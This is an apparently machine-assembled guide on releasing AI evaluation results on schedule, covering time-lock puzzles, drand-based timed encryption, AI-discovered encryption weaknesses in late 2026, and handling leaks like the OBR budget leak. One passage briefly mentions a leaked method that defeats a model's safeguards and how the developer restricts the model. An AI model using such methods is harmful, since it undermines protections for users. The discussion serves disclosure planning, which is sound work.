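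Their puzzle hides the key behind a long calculation that a computer can't speed up by doing several parts at once. The publisher picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*. It also picks a random number *a* and a number of steps, *t*. If a computer can do *S* steps a second and the puzzle should last *T* seconds, then *t* = *S* × *T*. The publisher hides the key *K* in a number *C*, using the formula written out in *Time-lock puzzles* (2023):

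*C* = *K* + *a*^(2^*t*) (mod *n*)

"Mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The publisher releases *C*, *n*, *a*, *t* and the encrypted report, but keeps *p* and *q* secret. To find *K*, a solver has to start with *a* and repeat the same step *t* times: square the number and take the remainder. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so adding more computers doesn't make the process faster.

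The publisher can take a shortcut because it knows *p* and *q*. Suppose *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *n* = 77, *a* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver starts with *a* and squares ten times modulo *n*, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The publisher calculates (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60, then divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, leaving a remainder of 4. It then needs only 2^4, which is 16. If the key is 50, the publisher releases *C* = 66, and the solver subtracts 16 to recover the key. With the much larger numbers used in practice, the publisher needs a fraction of a second to build a puzzle that takes years to solve.

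A time-lock puzzle can be solved too early because nobody can predict how fast a future solver's computer will be. In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle called LCS35, which required about 80 trillion squarings and which he meant to last about 35 years, but it lasted only 20. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest credited "Bernard first and then Simon and team second". Bernard Fabrot had run an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years, while Simon Peffers' team used specially programmed chips and needed only about two months.

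Some chips can solve a time-lock puzzle roughly 20 times as fast as an ordinary computer. If an evaluator built a puzzle to last 24 hours on an ordinary computer, someone with such chips could open it in about 72 minutes and trade on the results for most of a day. Because the solving time depends on the hardware, a puzzle is a poor way to set a release hour. It is more useful as a backup for opening a report after some months if everyone who holds the key has disappeared.

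### Keys that appear on schedule

A public randomness service can provide the clock that a puzzle lacks. One such service, drand, publishes a new unpredictable number at fixed intervals, called rounds. In March 2023 it had more than 21 servers, run by 18 organisations including Cloudflare (drand, 2023). The servers hold shares of a secret key, much like the holders in a three-of-five split, and no single operator ever holds the whole key. To produce each random number, more than half of the servers must sign the round's number with their shares.

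Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, in *tlock*, showed how to use these signatures for timed encryption. Their scheme uses a form of encryption in which any label, such as a name or a number, can serve as the address of a message. The publisher addresses its message to a future round, and the operators' joint signature on that round is the key that opens it. A release works like this:

1. The publisher works out which round falls at the release hour. If a new round comes every three seconds, a release 24 hours away is 28,800 rounds ahead.
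2. It encrypts the report with a random key.
3. It encrypts that key to the chosen round and publishes both encrypted files.
4. At the release hour the operators publish their signature, as they do for every round, and anyone can use it to recover the key and open the report.

The publisher has to lock the key separately because the software handles only very short messages. Docs.rs' *tlock* gives the message size as 16 bytes, enough for a 128-bit key but not for a report.

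The operators never see the report and don't need to know it exists. After step 3, readers can still open the report on time even if the publisher loses its internet connection or goes out of business.

Gailly and colleagues list earlier services with the same aim, one from HP in 2002 and a 2006 design by Rabin and Thorpe that also divided the secret key among several parties. Tlock's advantage is that it uses a network that already publishes signatures for other purposes.

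Sealing a report with drand still relies on the operators' honesty. If enough of them colluded, they could sign future rounds early and open every report waiting for those rounds. With 21 servers, they would need at least 11. When an organisation joins, drand gives the members new shares but keeps the same public key, so already sealed files will still open. This also means former operators who secretly kept enough old shares could rebuild the secret key. If too many servers failed, the report would open late or never, so the publisher should keep an ordinary copy ready to upload.

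### A release nobody can stop

The main objection to timed decryption is that the publisher can't cancel or delay it. Suppose an evaluator has sealed the description of a software flaw to open in 30 days. On day 28, the software's maker reports that its fix breaks hospital computers and asks for two more weeks. The evaluator wants to agree, but copies of the sealed file have already spread widely and will open on day 30.

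Extensions like this are rare in ordinary disclosure but can matter a great deal. If Project Zero had sealed its reports on Spectre and Meltdown to open after the usual 90 days, the reports would have come out 126 days before the extended deadline. Errors are a smaller problem because the publisher can post a correction when the file opens. Even so, a wrong number could move share prices before people see the correction.

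Sometimes, though, a publisher may want to give up the power to stop a release. A developer preparing to sell shares might press an evaluator to hold a bad score until after the sale. Officials might become nervous about a report when a new government is coming in, as reportedly happened with the NIST study of AI safeguards that never came out. Once thousands of people have the sealed file, threatening the evaluator is pointless because it can no longer hold back the results.

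Timed decryption suits results that are harmful only if some people learn them early, such as a headline score. It is a bad choice for results that shouldn't be released until a flaw is fixed. The evaluator should wait until the developer's comment period has ended before sealing the file. Otherwise it loses the chance to correct mistakes, and it may break its contract by distributing confidential text, even encrypted.

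An evaluator that is unsure can seal a one-page statement instead of the full report. The page might give the model's name, the date the tests ended, the main score and the date the evaluator expects to publish the rest. If the full report is late, the public will know that it exists and can ask who is holding it up. A split key is usually better for the full report, because the holders can jointly stop the release if there is a good reason, but no holder can block it alone.

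### Which tools use elliptic curves

The mathematics behind some of these tools has been under review since December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced their encryption findings without naming the algorithms. The tools don't all depend on the same mathematics:

| Tool | What its security depends on | Elliptic curves? |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A hash function such as SHA-3 | No |
| Encrypted file | A cipher such as AES | No |
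| Split key | Algebra that holds against any computer | No |
| Time-lock puzzle | The difficulty of splitting *n* into *p* and *q*, and of speeding up repeated squaring | No |
| tlock | Signatures on a curve called BLS12-381 | Yes |

Many encryption systems use elliptic curves, a family of equations, because they allow short keys. HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* reports that NBC News cited an unnamed person who said the findings affected two widely used curves, P-256 and Curve25519, but not RSA, an older system that depends on the difficulty of factoring. It also reports that Cloudflare's chief executive told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. No official statement has confirmed either account.

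tlock uses a different curve from the two in NBC's report, and the public statements don't settle whether the weaknesses affect it. If the weaknesses do affect it, someone might be able to forge the operators' signatures and open sealed reports early. Until more is known, a publisher shouldn't rely on tlock alone for results that would do serious harm if they came out early.

In July 2026, Anthropic described an attack that Claude had found on a weakened version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. The attack didn't affect any system in use.

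A publisher that avoids tlock may still use elliptic curves without realising it, because most secure websites and messaging apps depend on them. If it sends the five shares of a key through such an app, someone who can break the app's encryption could collect three of them. For a very sensitive report, the holders can meet and take their shares home on paper.

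## The encryption findings of November and December 2026

The fullest recent case of a staged release of AI test results involves the same weaknesses that cast doubt on tlock. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about them privately, and the public at first received only a warning. Two days before that warning, Anthropic published theoretical papers about a different kind of encryption, and many people confused the two.

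| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the discovery | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What it affects | The mathematics behind two new encryption standards, at sizes nobody uses | Some of the encryption that protects the internet now |
| Who heard early | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government and at least one other company |
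| What the public received | Four papers with proofs, on November 30 | A warning on December 2, then a statement from the finders on December 5 |

### What the lattice papers contain

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one yet, but NIST has approved replacements, called post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either standard means solving problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which gets very hard as the number of dimensions grows.

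Both standards keep their keys short by using structured lattices, whose numbers come in blocks with a repeating pattern. Unreleased Claude models found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that pattern. As the blocks get larger, the new attack slows down much less than older attacks, but it is still far slower than them at the block sizes people use.

Two invented formulas show how both can be true. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps for blocks of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 256, the block size in both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one 2^1,024. At *n* = 8,192, the new attack is faster, with 2^2,704 steps against 2^4,096. But the stronger versions of both standards use more blocks of the same size, so *n* stays at 256.

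The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, which makes the attack impractical. The group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether it will ever beat older ones. The other three papers were good news because they strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

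Anthropic gave several of the group's members advance copies on November 16. It also shared drafts with the US government, according to the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The papers and the group's assessment came out on November 30.

Two weeks was not unreasonable for this. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude took about a week to find a faster attack on the weakened version of AES, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure the method was correct. Without the outside review, readers would have learned that an AI company could attack the new standards in theory, with only that company's word that the attack was harmless.

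Anthropic had released an earlier finding in much the same way. Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as another post-quantum standard. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it in July, at the same moment as a notice went to NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. HAWK was only a candidate, so an investor or an attacker had little to gain from hearing about the attack early.

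### How the rumours spread

The text of the lattice papers seems to have stayed private until November 30, but word got out that something was coming.

On November 24 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA. The next day he wrote that he was "virtually certain" the AI companies had results that would break some encryption now in use, though he didn't know which. On November 27 he added that he had specific information about a theoretical advance that would appear soon and wouldn't put existing systems in imminent danger. He said he had no concrete information about the more dangerous findings but had to take the rumours seriously. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports this sequence and adds that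 Aaronson later complained about posts on X that exaggerated his words.

His account of November 27 was very close to what happened. The theoretical advance appeared three days later, and the companies confirmed the more serious findings the following week. But someone who saw only a headline about "bombshells" would have missed the distinction between the two.

On November 26, Nature published a story about a possible breakthrough, and on November 28 the Guardian reported on the rumours. Fakti's *Experts warn of a possible AI breakthrough affecting key institutions* reports that the Guardian's experts also raised the possibility that AI had proved that some way of breaking encryption does not exist. The same day, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase responded that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate, practical threat, according to Mediasat.

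Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, had heard about results on factoring, elliptic curves and a lattice problem called Ring-LWE, according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*. Anthropic's papers did cover some versions of Ring-LWE, and later reports pointed to elliptic curves. The factoring rumour may be a garbled account of a paper Google published that week, which had no practical use for breaking encryption.

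Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, thought it telling that none of the many mathematical results produced by AI concerned encryption. He said the companies were probably hiding such papers or selling them to governments, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, which cites The Times. He was right that they were holding something back, but the companies have said only that they reported their findings to the US government, and no evidence of a sale has emerged.

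The review group has asked AI companies to publish what they tried to break, which systems resisted and how much effort they put in. Regular reports would make silence less alarming, but leaving a system out of a report would suggest that it had been broken. If a company listed the curve P-256 as unbroken in March, April and May and left it out in June, attackers would know where to look. A company could reduce this risk by publishing each report a year late.

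### What the review group's website revealed

The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises on how to disclose a break in encryption and notify the people it affects. Its website went up before its first statement was ready. At about 3:30 a.m. New York time on Sunday, November 29, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the site on X. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, and some readers were predicting a major announcement from Anthropic, according to The Block. Weis replied that the group was independent and that his post wasn't an announcement.

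The readers' reasoning was partly sound. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance of an announcement that week. Suppose also that a group like this has a 50% chance of appearing in a week with an announcement and a 5% chance in any other week. Its appearance should raise the estimate to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 71%. But a harmless finding needs outside review as much as a terrible one, so the website was poor evidence that anything was broken. An announcement did come within two days, but the papers did not contain a working attack.

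The group could have avoided most of this by launching in a quiet month or by keeping its website offline until it had a statement to post.

Some of the group's members also have ties to businesses that the findings could affect. The Block notes that Justin Thaler is a research partner at the venture capital firm a16z and Chris Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, which runs a cryptocurrency. There is no sign that either misused anything, and the group hasn't named the members who received drafts. But a publisher should ask reviewers about such ties before sending advance copies, since traders would pay well to know that a coin's encryption is safe.

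Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an advance copy, tried to calm people on the Monday. He posted that the result was "very significant" but didn't concern RSA, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. He added that he didn't believe it affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. These posts probably helped, but each reassurance also ruled out a possible target, and people were already discussing lattices before the papers appeared.

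### The warning of December 2

On Wednesday, December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government secrets and breaks other countries' codes, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat". In a separate statement that day that sounded much calmer, the NSA and two other US government offices said recent AI advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

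One explanation comes from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the encryption code for the programming language Go. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he suggests that the attack may be barely practical, so only a few organisations could afford to run it. The two statements also had different audiences. A foreign intelligence service can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has a working attack. A military plan might still be sensitive in ten years, while a bank's one-time login code expires in minutes, so the same weakness can be serious for the NSA's audience and minor for most other people. A single document explaining this would have been clearer than two that seemed to disagree.

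That day, eight companies backed the call to move faster. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* names Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds Cloudflare and Oracle. The list included both companies that had made the findings, without identifying them as the finders.

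According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from those in the lattice papers, but wouldn't name the companies that had made it. Some readers were still likely to connect the two, since The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* described both the unnamed companies' disclosures and Anthropic's lattice research under the heading "What prompted the warning".

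NBC News named OpenAI and Anthropic as the finders. According to HeadTopics, NBC's source said that unreleased research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break the curves P-256 and Curve25519.

The companies confirmed their role on Saturday, December 5. In the joint statement on OpenAI's website, they said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

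Without dates, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they told the government "promptly", or see how long the government then waited to warn everyone else. The companies may fear that a discovery date would show which generation of models could find the weaknesses, and so how soon a rival might find them too. But they could have published the number of days between discovery and report, which would reveal much less.

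### Working backwards from the advice

Valsorda published his analysis at 19:03 UTC on December 2, shortly after the NSA's advisory appeared. He compared the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for with those it would still accept:

1. The NSA listed elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which includes P-256.
2. It listed EdDSA, a signature method that people mostly use with Curve25519.
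3. It listed pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about the same strength as P-256.
4. It didn't list RSA. It accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or the larger curve P-384, where operators can't yet use post-quantum methods.

Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, since a better quantum attack wouldn't be much of a threat until someone built a large quantum computer. The NSA hasn't confirmed any of this. But BLS12-381, the curve that tlock uses, belongs to the pairing-based group, so the advisory is another reason not to rely on tlock alone.

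The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NSA told operators to check for anything outside its approved algorithms, and its older approved set, from 2015, already left out P-256. The NSA would probably have flagged P-256 even if nobody had discovered anything. Its urgency had changed, and so had its attitude to hybrids, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method. It had opposed hybrids but now allowed them because they were the quickest fix available.

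Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites as another clue that Google's Chrome browser was dropping only certificates that used P-256. Wang also suspects that the NSA has known about the weakness for at least eleven years. In 2015 the agency told suppliers who hadn't yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. It gave quantum computers as its reason, but Wang finds this unconvincing because they would break RSA too.

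Wang speculates that the NSA may have opposed hybrids because it secretly knew that elliptic curves were weak. Valsorda reads some of the same evidence differently and thinks the NSA's change of mind supports the simpler explanation that it wanted to avoid extra complexity.

Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, suggested two explanations for the notice on the day it came out, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). A company might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms, whose difficulty protects elliptic-curve cryptography, or the NSA might have been worried about the lattice result. The official who spoke to The Wall Street Journal ruled out the lattice explanation.

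Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". He advised assuming that RSA was affected, but NBC's source contradicted this. Prince may have been acting out of caution or trying to avoid revealing the target. An organisation that followed his advice could feel unable to use RSA as a temporary measure, which the NSA recommends.

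The NSA could have hidden the target by telling everyone to abandon all older public-key encryption at once. But some systems can't yet use post-quantum certificates, so their operators need an older method in the meantime. Telling them which ones are still acceptable also gives attackers a good idea of which ones aren't.

### What the markets did

Bitcoin traded above $59,000 before the NSA's notice. It then fell 14% to below $51,000, according to HeadTopics. By noon in London on December 3, Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, had reported a two-year low. On December 5 Bitcoin reached $41,328, about 30% below its price before the notice. Bitcoin's owners approve payments with elliptic curve signatures, so an attacker who could work out their private keys could steal their coins.

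Shares in the exchange Coinbase fell by 9.9%, and those in Strategy, which owns a large amount of bitcoin, fell by 15.5%. Shares in companies that might help repair the damage rose, including Cloudflare by 13.3% and Palo Alto Networks by 14.2%.

These opposite moves are fairly good evidence that investors were reacting to the encryption news, since both groups would probably have fallen in a general decline in share prices. They don't show how much of bitcoin's fall came from the notice, because Prince's posts and NBC's report followed within days, and the companies published their statement on the last day of that period. Falling prices can also force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell. The price before the notice already reflected more than a week of rumours, so measuring from $59,000 could understate the total effect. A better study would look at prices minute by minute around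 each announcement, as economists did with the Michigan sentiment index.

The NSA also released its notice at an awkward time. Valsorda's post went up at 2:03 p.m. in New York, so the notice was out well before the stock exchange closed. Anthropic's lattice papers had appeared on a Monday night and the joint statement on a Saturday, which gave shareholders some hours to read them before the stock market opened, though bitcoin trades around the clock.

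### Was it right to warn people without the details?

The case for doing so is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. A software maker has to understand a flaw to repair it, but an operator can install post-quantum encryption without knowing how the attack on older encryption works. Cloudflare reports that 73% of human traffic to its network already uses post-quantum encryption. The government also could not have told only the defenders, because nearly every organisation with a website is one of them.

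One objection is that the secrecy has no clear end. A 30-day deadline would be reckless because some cash machines and industrial controllers need new hardware, and replacing it may take years. Until then, the NSA could use the weaknesses against other countries. Publishing the reasons for continued secrecy once a year, with a date for the next review, would at least stop the secrecy from becoming permanent by default.

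Secrecy may not last that long. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, and Wang expects a Chinese model to reach the same result within about a year. HeadTopics mentions a report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. That would leave fewer people able to leak or steal an attack, but defenders would learn more slowly which other systems are weak. In their joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

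Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had led to undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Kobeissi asked why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure people.

They were largely right about the lattice papers. Anthropic could have said on November 27 that its coming papers posed no threat to systems in use. But it probably couldn't have given the broader assurance people wanted, that it knew of no threat to current encryption. The companies found the other weaknesses "in recent months", so Anthropic may well have known about them by then. If it had denied only the lattice threat, careful readers would have noticed that it hadn't ruled out others.

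The order of the two releases made things worse. On Monday, Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On Wednesday, the NSA urged operators to adopt those standards as fast as possible. An organisation that paused its migration after Monday's news would have done the wrong thing, though both Anthropic and the review group had advised against pausing. One argument for this order is Valsorda's view that the lattice papers should give people confidence, because they showed that AI companies had tried to break the new standards and found nothing practical.

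The NSA's advice was also hard to follow. Even Valsorda, a specialist, had to infer what it meant, and a hospital's IT manager would have had little chance of working it out. The NSA gained little by leaving everyone else confused when an expert could infer the target from its published list within hours.

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Knodel argues that at such moments the information environment can threaten trust in secure communications more than the weaknesses themselves do. This fits the week before the lattice papers, when people panicked about a result that endangered nobody. But she published on December 3, two days before the companies confirmed that they had also found weaknesses in encryption people actually use. Bitcoin was still above $59,000 after more than a week of rumours, and the 30% fall came after an official warning.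 Some of the early alarm was also useful. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the second-largest cryptocurrency, doubled its protocol security team on November 24, eight days before the NSA first told people to hurry.

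## Responding when results escape early

The companies behind the encryption findings had more than a week of rumours to work out what to say, but a publisher whose file is already circulating has only minutes. Pictures of the OBR's forecast were spreading widely online about seven minutes after its staff learned of the leak. People make poor decisions at that speed, so the publisher should settle who decides, and by what rule, before it sends out any advance copies.

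### The first hour

| Minutes after the first warning | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ask whoever reported the leak for the link or a copy, and start writing down times | Person who takes the call |
| 5–10 | Compare the leaked text with the numbered versions and list which parts are out | Lead author |
| 5–15 | Block the file, delete the delivery network's copies and leave the logs alone | Web team |
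| 10–15 | Phone anyone the leak endangers | Security lead |
| 10–15 | Get all the partners on one call | Release lead |
| 15–20 | Decide whether to publish or hold | Release lead |
| 20–30 | Issue the statement, with the report if the decision is to publish | All publishers |
| 30–60 | Check every page from outside and release journalists from the embargo if the results are out | Web team and press office |
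| Same day | Ask suppliers to save their logs and send copies | Web team |

OBR staff first heard of the leak from a journalist. According to the timeline in the NCSC report, they didn't learn which web address was open until nine minutes later, when Treasury officials told them. Asking the journalist for the link might have saved that time.

The publisher probably won't find out in the first hour who has the results. It should assume that traders have them if a news agency has published them or prices have moved. *UK's OBR publishes economic outlook ahead of Reeves' budget speech* (Paul, 2025) reported that the pound briefly jumped to its high for the session and that UK government bond prices rose sharply.

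The web team should block the file and leave the rest of the website open. The OBR had locked its whole site with a password. It removed the password at 12:14:36, just before posting a statement on the front page, presumably so that people could read the statement. Once the official version is out, the leaked address should lead to it. At the OBR, nearly all requests to the leaked address kept failing until 16:28, almost three hours after the official release. Almost 162,000 requests failed between the renaming of the file and 16:28. Many were probably repeated attempts, but some must have come from people clicking on an old link to a document that was already public.

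If the leaked file is the finished report and contains nothing harmful, the web team can leave it up and link to it from the front page. Taking it down and putting it back 20 minutes later would only extend the head start of the people who already have it.

In a joint release, the person with the power to stop publication should also be able to bring it forward. If one partner doesn't answer within ten minutes, the others should go ahead. The evaluator's contract with the developer has to allow this, or the developer could block an early release by not answering.

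### When to publish at once

The release lead can apply a short rule:

- If some outsiders have the results and others don't, and the rest of the report would do no lasting harm, release everything to everyone at once.
- If part of the report would help attackers, release the rest at once and warn the people who can defend against that part.

If the logs show that nobody opened an exposed file, the publisher can block access to it and keep the planned release time. If a draft leaks while the developer is still checking it, the evaluator should say that the draft is real, that its figures may change and when the final report will appear.

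Anyone could force an early release by leaking a single page, and someone who had bet on the report's release date might do so. The publisher can look for such bets afterwards, but holding the report back to thwart one gambler would put every other reader at a disadvantage.

Suppose the joint release is planned for 20:30 UTC on November 3, 2027, and at 15:10 a reporter tells the evaluator that a table of the model's scores is circulating in a traders' chat group. The New York Stock Exchange is open until 20:00 UTC, so holding the report would let the group trade on the scores for almost five more hours. The three organisations should publish everything as soon as they can, perhaps by 15:40, because the leak has already removed the benefit of waiting until evening. If the table came from an old draft and a score has since changed, the statement should give both the old and new figures. If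 the developer is publicly traded and its own staff accidentally revealed the scores, Regulation FD may also set a legal deadline.

**A leaked attack method.** Suppose the working attack on the file-transfer program leaks on day 12 of the sellers' 30 days. The remaining 18 days no longer give much protection. The evaluator should tell the three sellers within minutes and warn the 40 users it knows about to disconnect the program. It should then name the program publicly and explain how to switch it off, because there are probably other users. Naming the program will help some attackers find the flaw, but attackers with the leaked code can already exploit it. The evaluator still shouldn't post the code or link to it, since most attackers may not have seen it.

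If the method instead defeats the safeguards of a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict the model the same day. The evaluator can then withhold the description of the method until the developer has a proper fix.

**A leaked list of affected firms** is the hardest of the three cases, because people could use the names of the 40 organisations both to trade and to attack. Publishing the list would put investors on equal terms but would also give every attacker a set of targets. The evaluator should refuse to confirm any name, phone all 40 organisations within the hour and publish the results that don't identify them. Some traders will have an unfair advantage for a day or two, but that is less harmful than an attack on a hospital. A publicly traded company on the list can decide with its lawyers what to tell its shareholders.

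The evaluator should treat the three sellers' names differently. If those names leak, the evaluator should publish them with instructions, because customers can't disconnect a product without knowing which one it is.

### What the OBR told the public

The OBR posted its statement at 12:15, 34 minutes after the first Reuters alert. In the full text, available in MNI's *UK FISCAL*, it apologised for a "technical error", announced an investigation and listed who would receive the findings. It also gave the end of the chancellor's speech as the new release time.

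This was quick and mostly sensible, but the OBR claimed too much in two places. It wrote that the document "has been removed", when the delivery network would go on sending out copies for another four hours. It also promised that this wouldn't happen again, before anyone had established why it had happened. A publisher could prepare something more cautious:

> At 15:10 UTC today we learned that part of our report was available before its release. We are publishing the report now so that everyone can read it. The correct version is version 3, at this address. We have held back one section that could help attackers, and we are contacting the people who need it. Copies of the leaked text may still be online. We don't yet know how the text got out, and will give an update by 18:00 UTC tomorrow.

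That afternoon's decision to hold the official release is harder to judge. The main argument for it is that the forecast described taxes and spending that the chancellor was about to announce. The UK's ministerial code requires ministers to announce the most important policies to Parliament first when it is sitting. *Budget 2025* (Markson, 2025) quotes the deputy speaker calling early disclosure of a Budget a "supreme discourtesy" to the House of Commons. If the OBR had deliberately published at noon, an unelected forecaster would have announced the Budget. The forecast also normally comes out with the Treasury's account of the measures, without which readers might misunderstand them. The speech was also only 19 minutes away when the OBR posted its statement.

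Yet holding the forecast didn't let Parliament hear the news first. Zeffman's *Early release of Budget detail is totally surreal* describes Conservative MPs going through the document on their phones while the prime minister told the House that the measures were "literally 25 minutes" away. BBC journalists had reported nearly the whole Budget before the chancellor stood up. The hold also lasted until she sat down, 83 minutes after the statement. Meanwhile, investors who had saved the file could search all 203 pages, while most others relied on headlines and screenshots.

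The OBR was probably right not to overrule the chancellor and Parliament. The failure was that nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to a leak, so the Treasury, which owned the measures, had no plan for releasing everything early. An AI evaluator has no parliament entitled to see its results first, so it shouldn't hold them back after a leak as the OBR did.

The UK authorities have since started planning for another leak. In its February 2026 review, HM Treasury announced that it, the OBR and the Bank of England would write a protocol for early releases of market-sensitive information. They would draw on the Bank's existing plans for an interest rate decision that gets out early, and ask market participants which responses would be most useful. The guiding principle will probably be to avoid, as far as possible, leaving only some market participants with information they can trade on,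 which favours publishing immediately. The Treasury wanted the protocol in place well before the 2026 Budget, but the three institutions don't appear to have published it.

### The chair's resignation

On the day of the leak, the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, wrote to the head of Parliament's Treasury Committee. In *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025), he took full responsibility on the OBR's behalf and named the people who would oversee and advise the investigation. The next day he said on national radio that he was "personally mortified" (Claridge, 2025, *OBR calls in cyber expert over leaked budget analysis*). The inquiry published its findings on December 1, calling the leak the worst failure in the OBR's 15 years. Hughes resigned that day, saying in his resignation letter, quoted by Storey, that he needed to play his part in letting the organisation "quickly move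 on".

The chair's resignation may have worked. In the OBR annual report, the non-executive members wrote that staff morale had improved on the previous spring, partly out of gratitude for his prompt actions. But he resigned the day before he was due to give evidence to the Treasury Committee, and the OBR still had no permanent chair more than six months later. Staff elsewhere may also hesitate to report a leak if they conclude that their chief will lose the job over it, and that delay would be harmful because the response depends on the first few minutes.

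### How Anthropic and Google reacted

After closing its file store on March 26, Anthropic confirmed to Nolan that it was testing a new model with early customers and called the model a "step change" in capabilities. It also said its own AI tools had played no part in the exposure.

Anthropic was right to confirm that the model existed, since a denial would have been absurd with the draft announcement already out. But it didn't publish its detailed cyber results until 12 days later, on April 7. In the meantime, investors knew the company was claiming a large advance in cyber ability but had little evidence for judging the claim. If the scores were ready in March, Anthropic should have released them then and held back only the details of unrepaired flaws. They may not have been ready, though, since the company described the leaked files as early drafts.

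Google's reaction is less well documented. It took down the Gemini 3 Pro card but doesn't appear to have explained how the card got out. The card seems to have been finished, so Google could have left it up and linked to it. Removing it mostly kept the safety results from people who hadn't seen the post on X. Google may have wanted to release the card and the model together, but that is a weak reason for leaving some readers without results that others already had.

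### Answering a rumour

Often only a rumour gets out, and the publisher can't correct it without revealing the results. The usual answer is "no comment", which works only if the publisher gives it every time.

A publisher that gives the same answer to every rumour, true or false, does not reveal which ones are true. If reporters think a rumour has a 30% chance of being true, that answer leaves their estimate at 30%. If the publisher instead denies every false rumour and answers "no comment" to every true one, "no comment" confirms the rumour. If it denies only half of the false ones and answers "no comment" to all other rumours, "no comment" raises the estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%.

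A partial denial also reveals information. If a model has broken one of four products that seem equally likely, denying that it broke a particular one raises the chance for each of the others from 25% to 33%. A second denial raises it to 50%, and a third identifies the product. Each denial may be true and well meant, like the reassurances that cryptographers gave before the lattice papers came out.

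Staying silent can also let false stories spread, as happened to the OBR in the weeks before its leak. Fraser of Allander Institute's *UK Budget preview 4* explains that the OBR can't comment before a Budget because doing so would move markets and reveal privileged information. In Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Miles of the OBR said some people thought it had changed the dates it used for measuring interest rate expectations to help the government, when it had actually chosen them in July. Others wrongly thought its forecasts were swinging wildly. The OBR told Treasury officials that the stories were unhelpful, but waited until after the Budget to correct them in public.

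Harriett Baldwin, an MP on the committee, argued there had been a "false market" in government bonds, meaning that prices rested on a wrong impression that insiders could have corrected. She pointed out that the chancellor had the forecast by October 31 and spoke publicly about the bad news in it on November 4, but the Treasury didn't clarify the better news until November 14, when bond prices moved. Miles didn't accept that the chancellor had misled anyone. Either way, a "no comment" policy protects much less when only one of the organisations that hold the results follows it.

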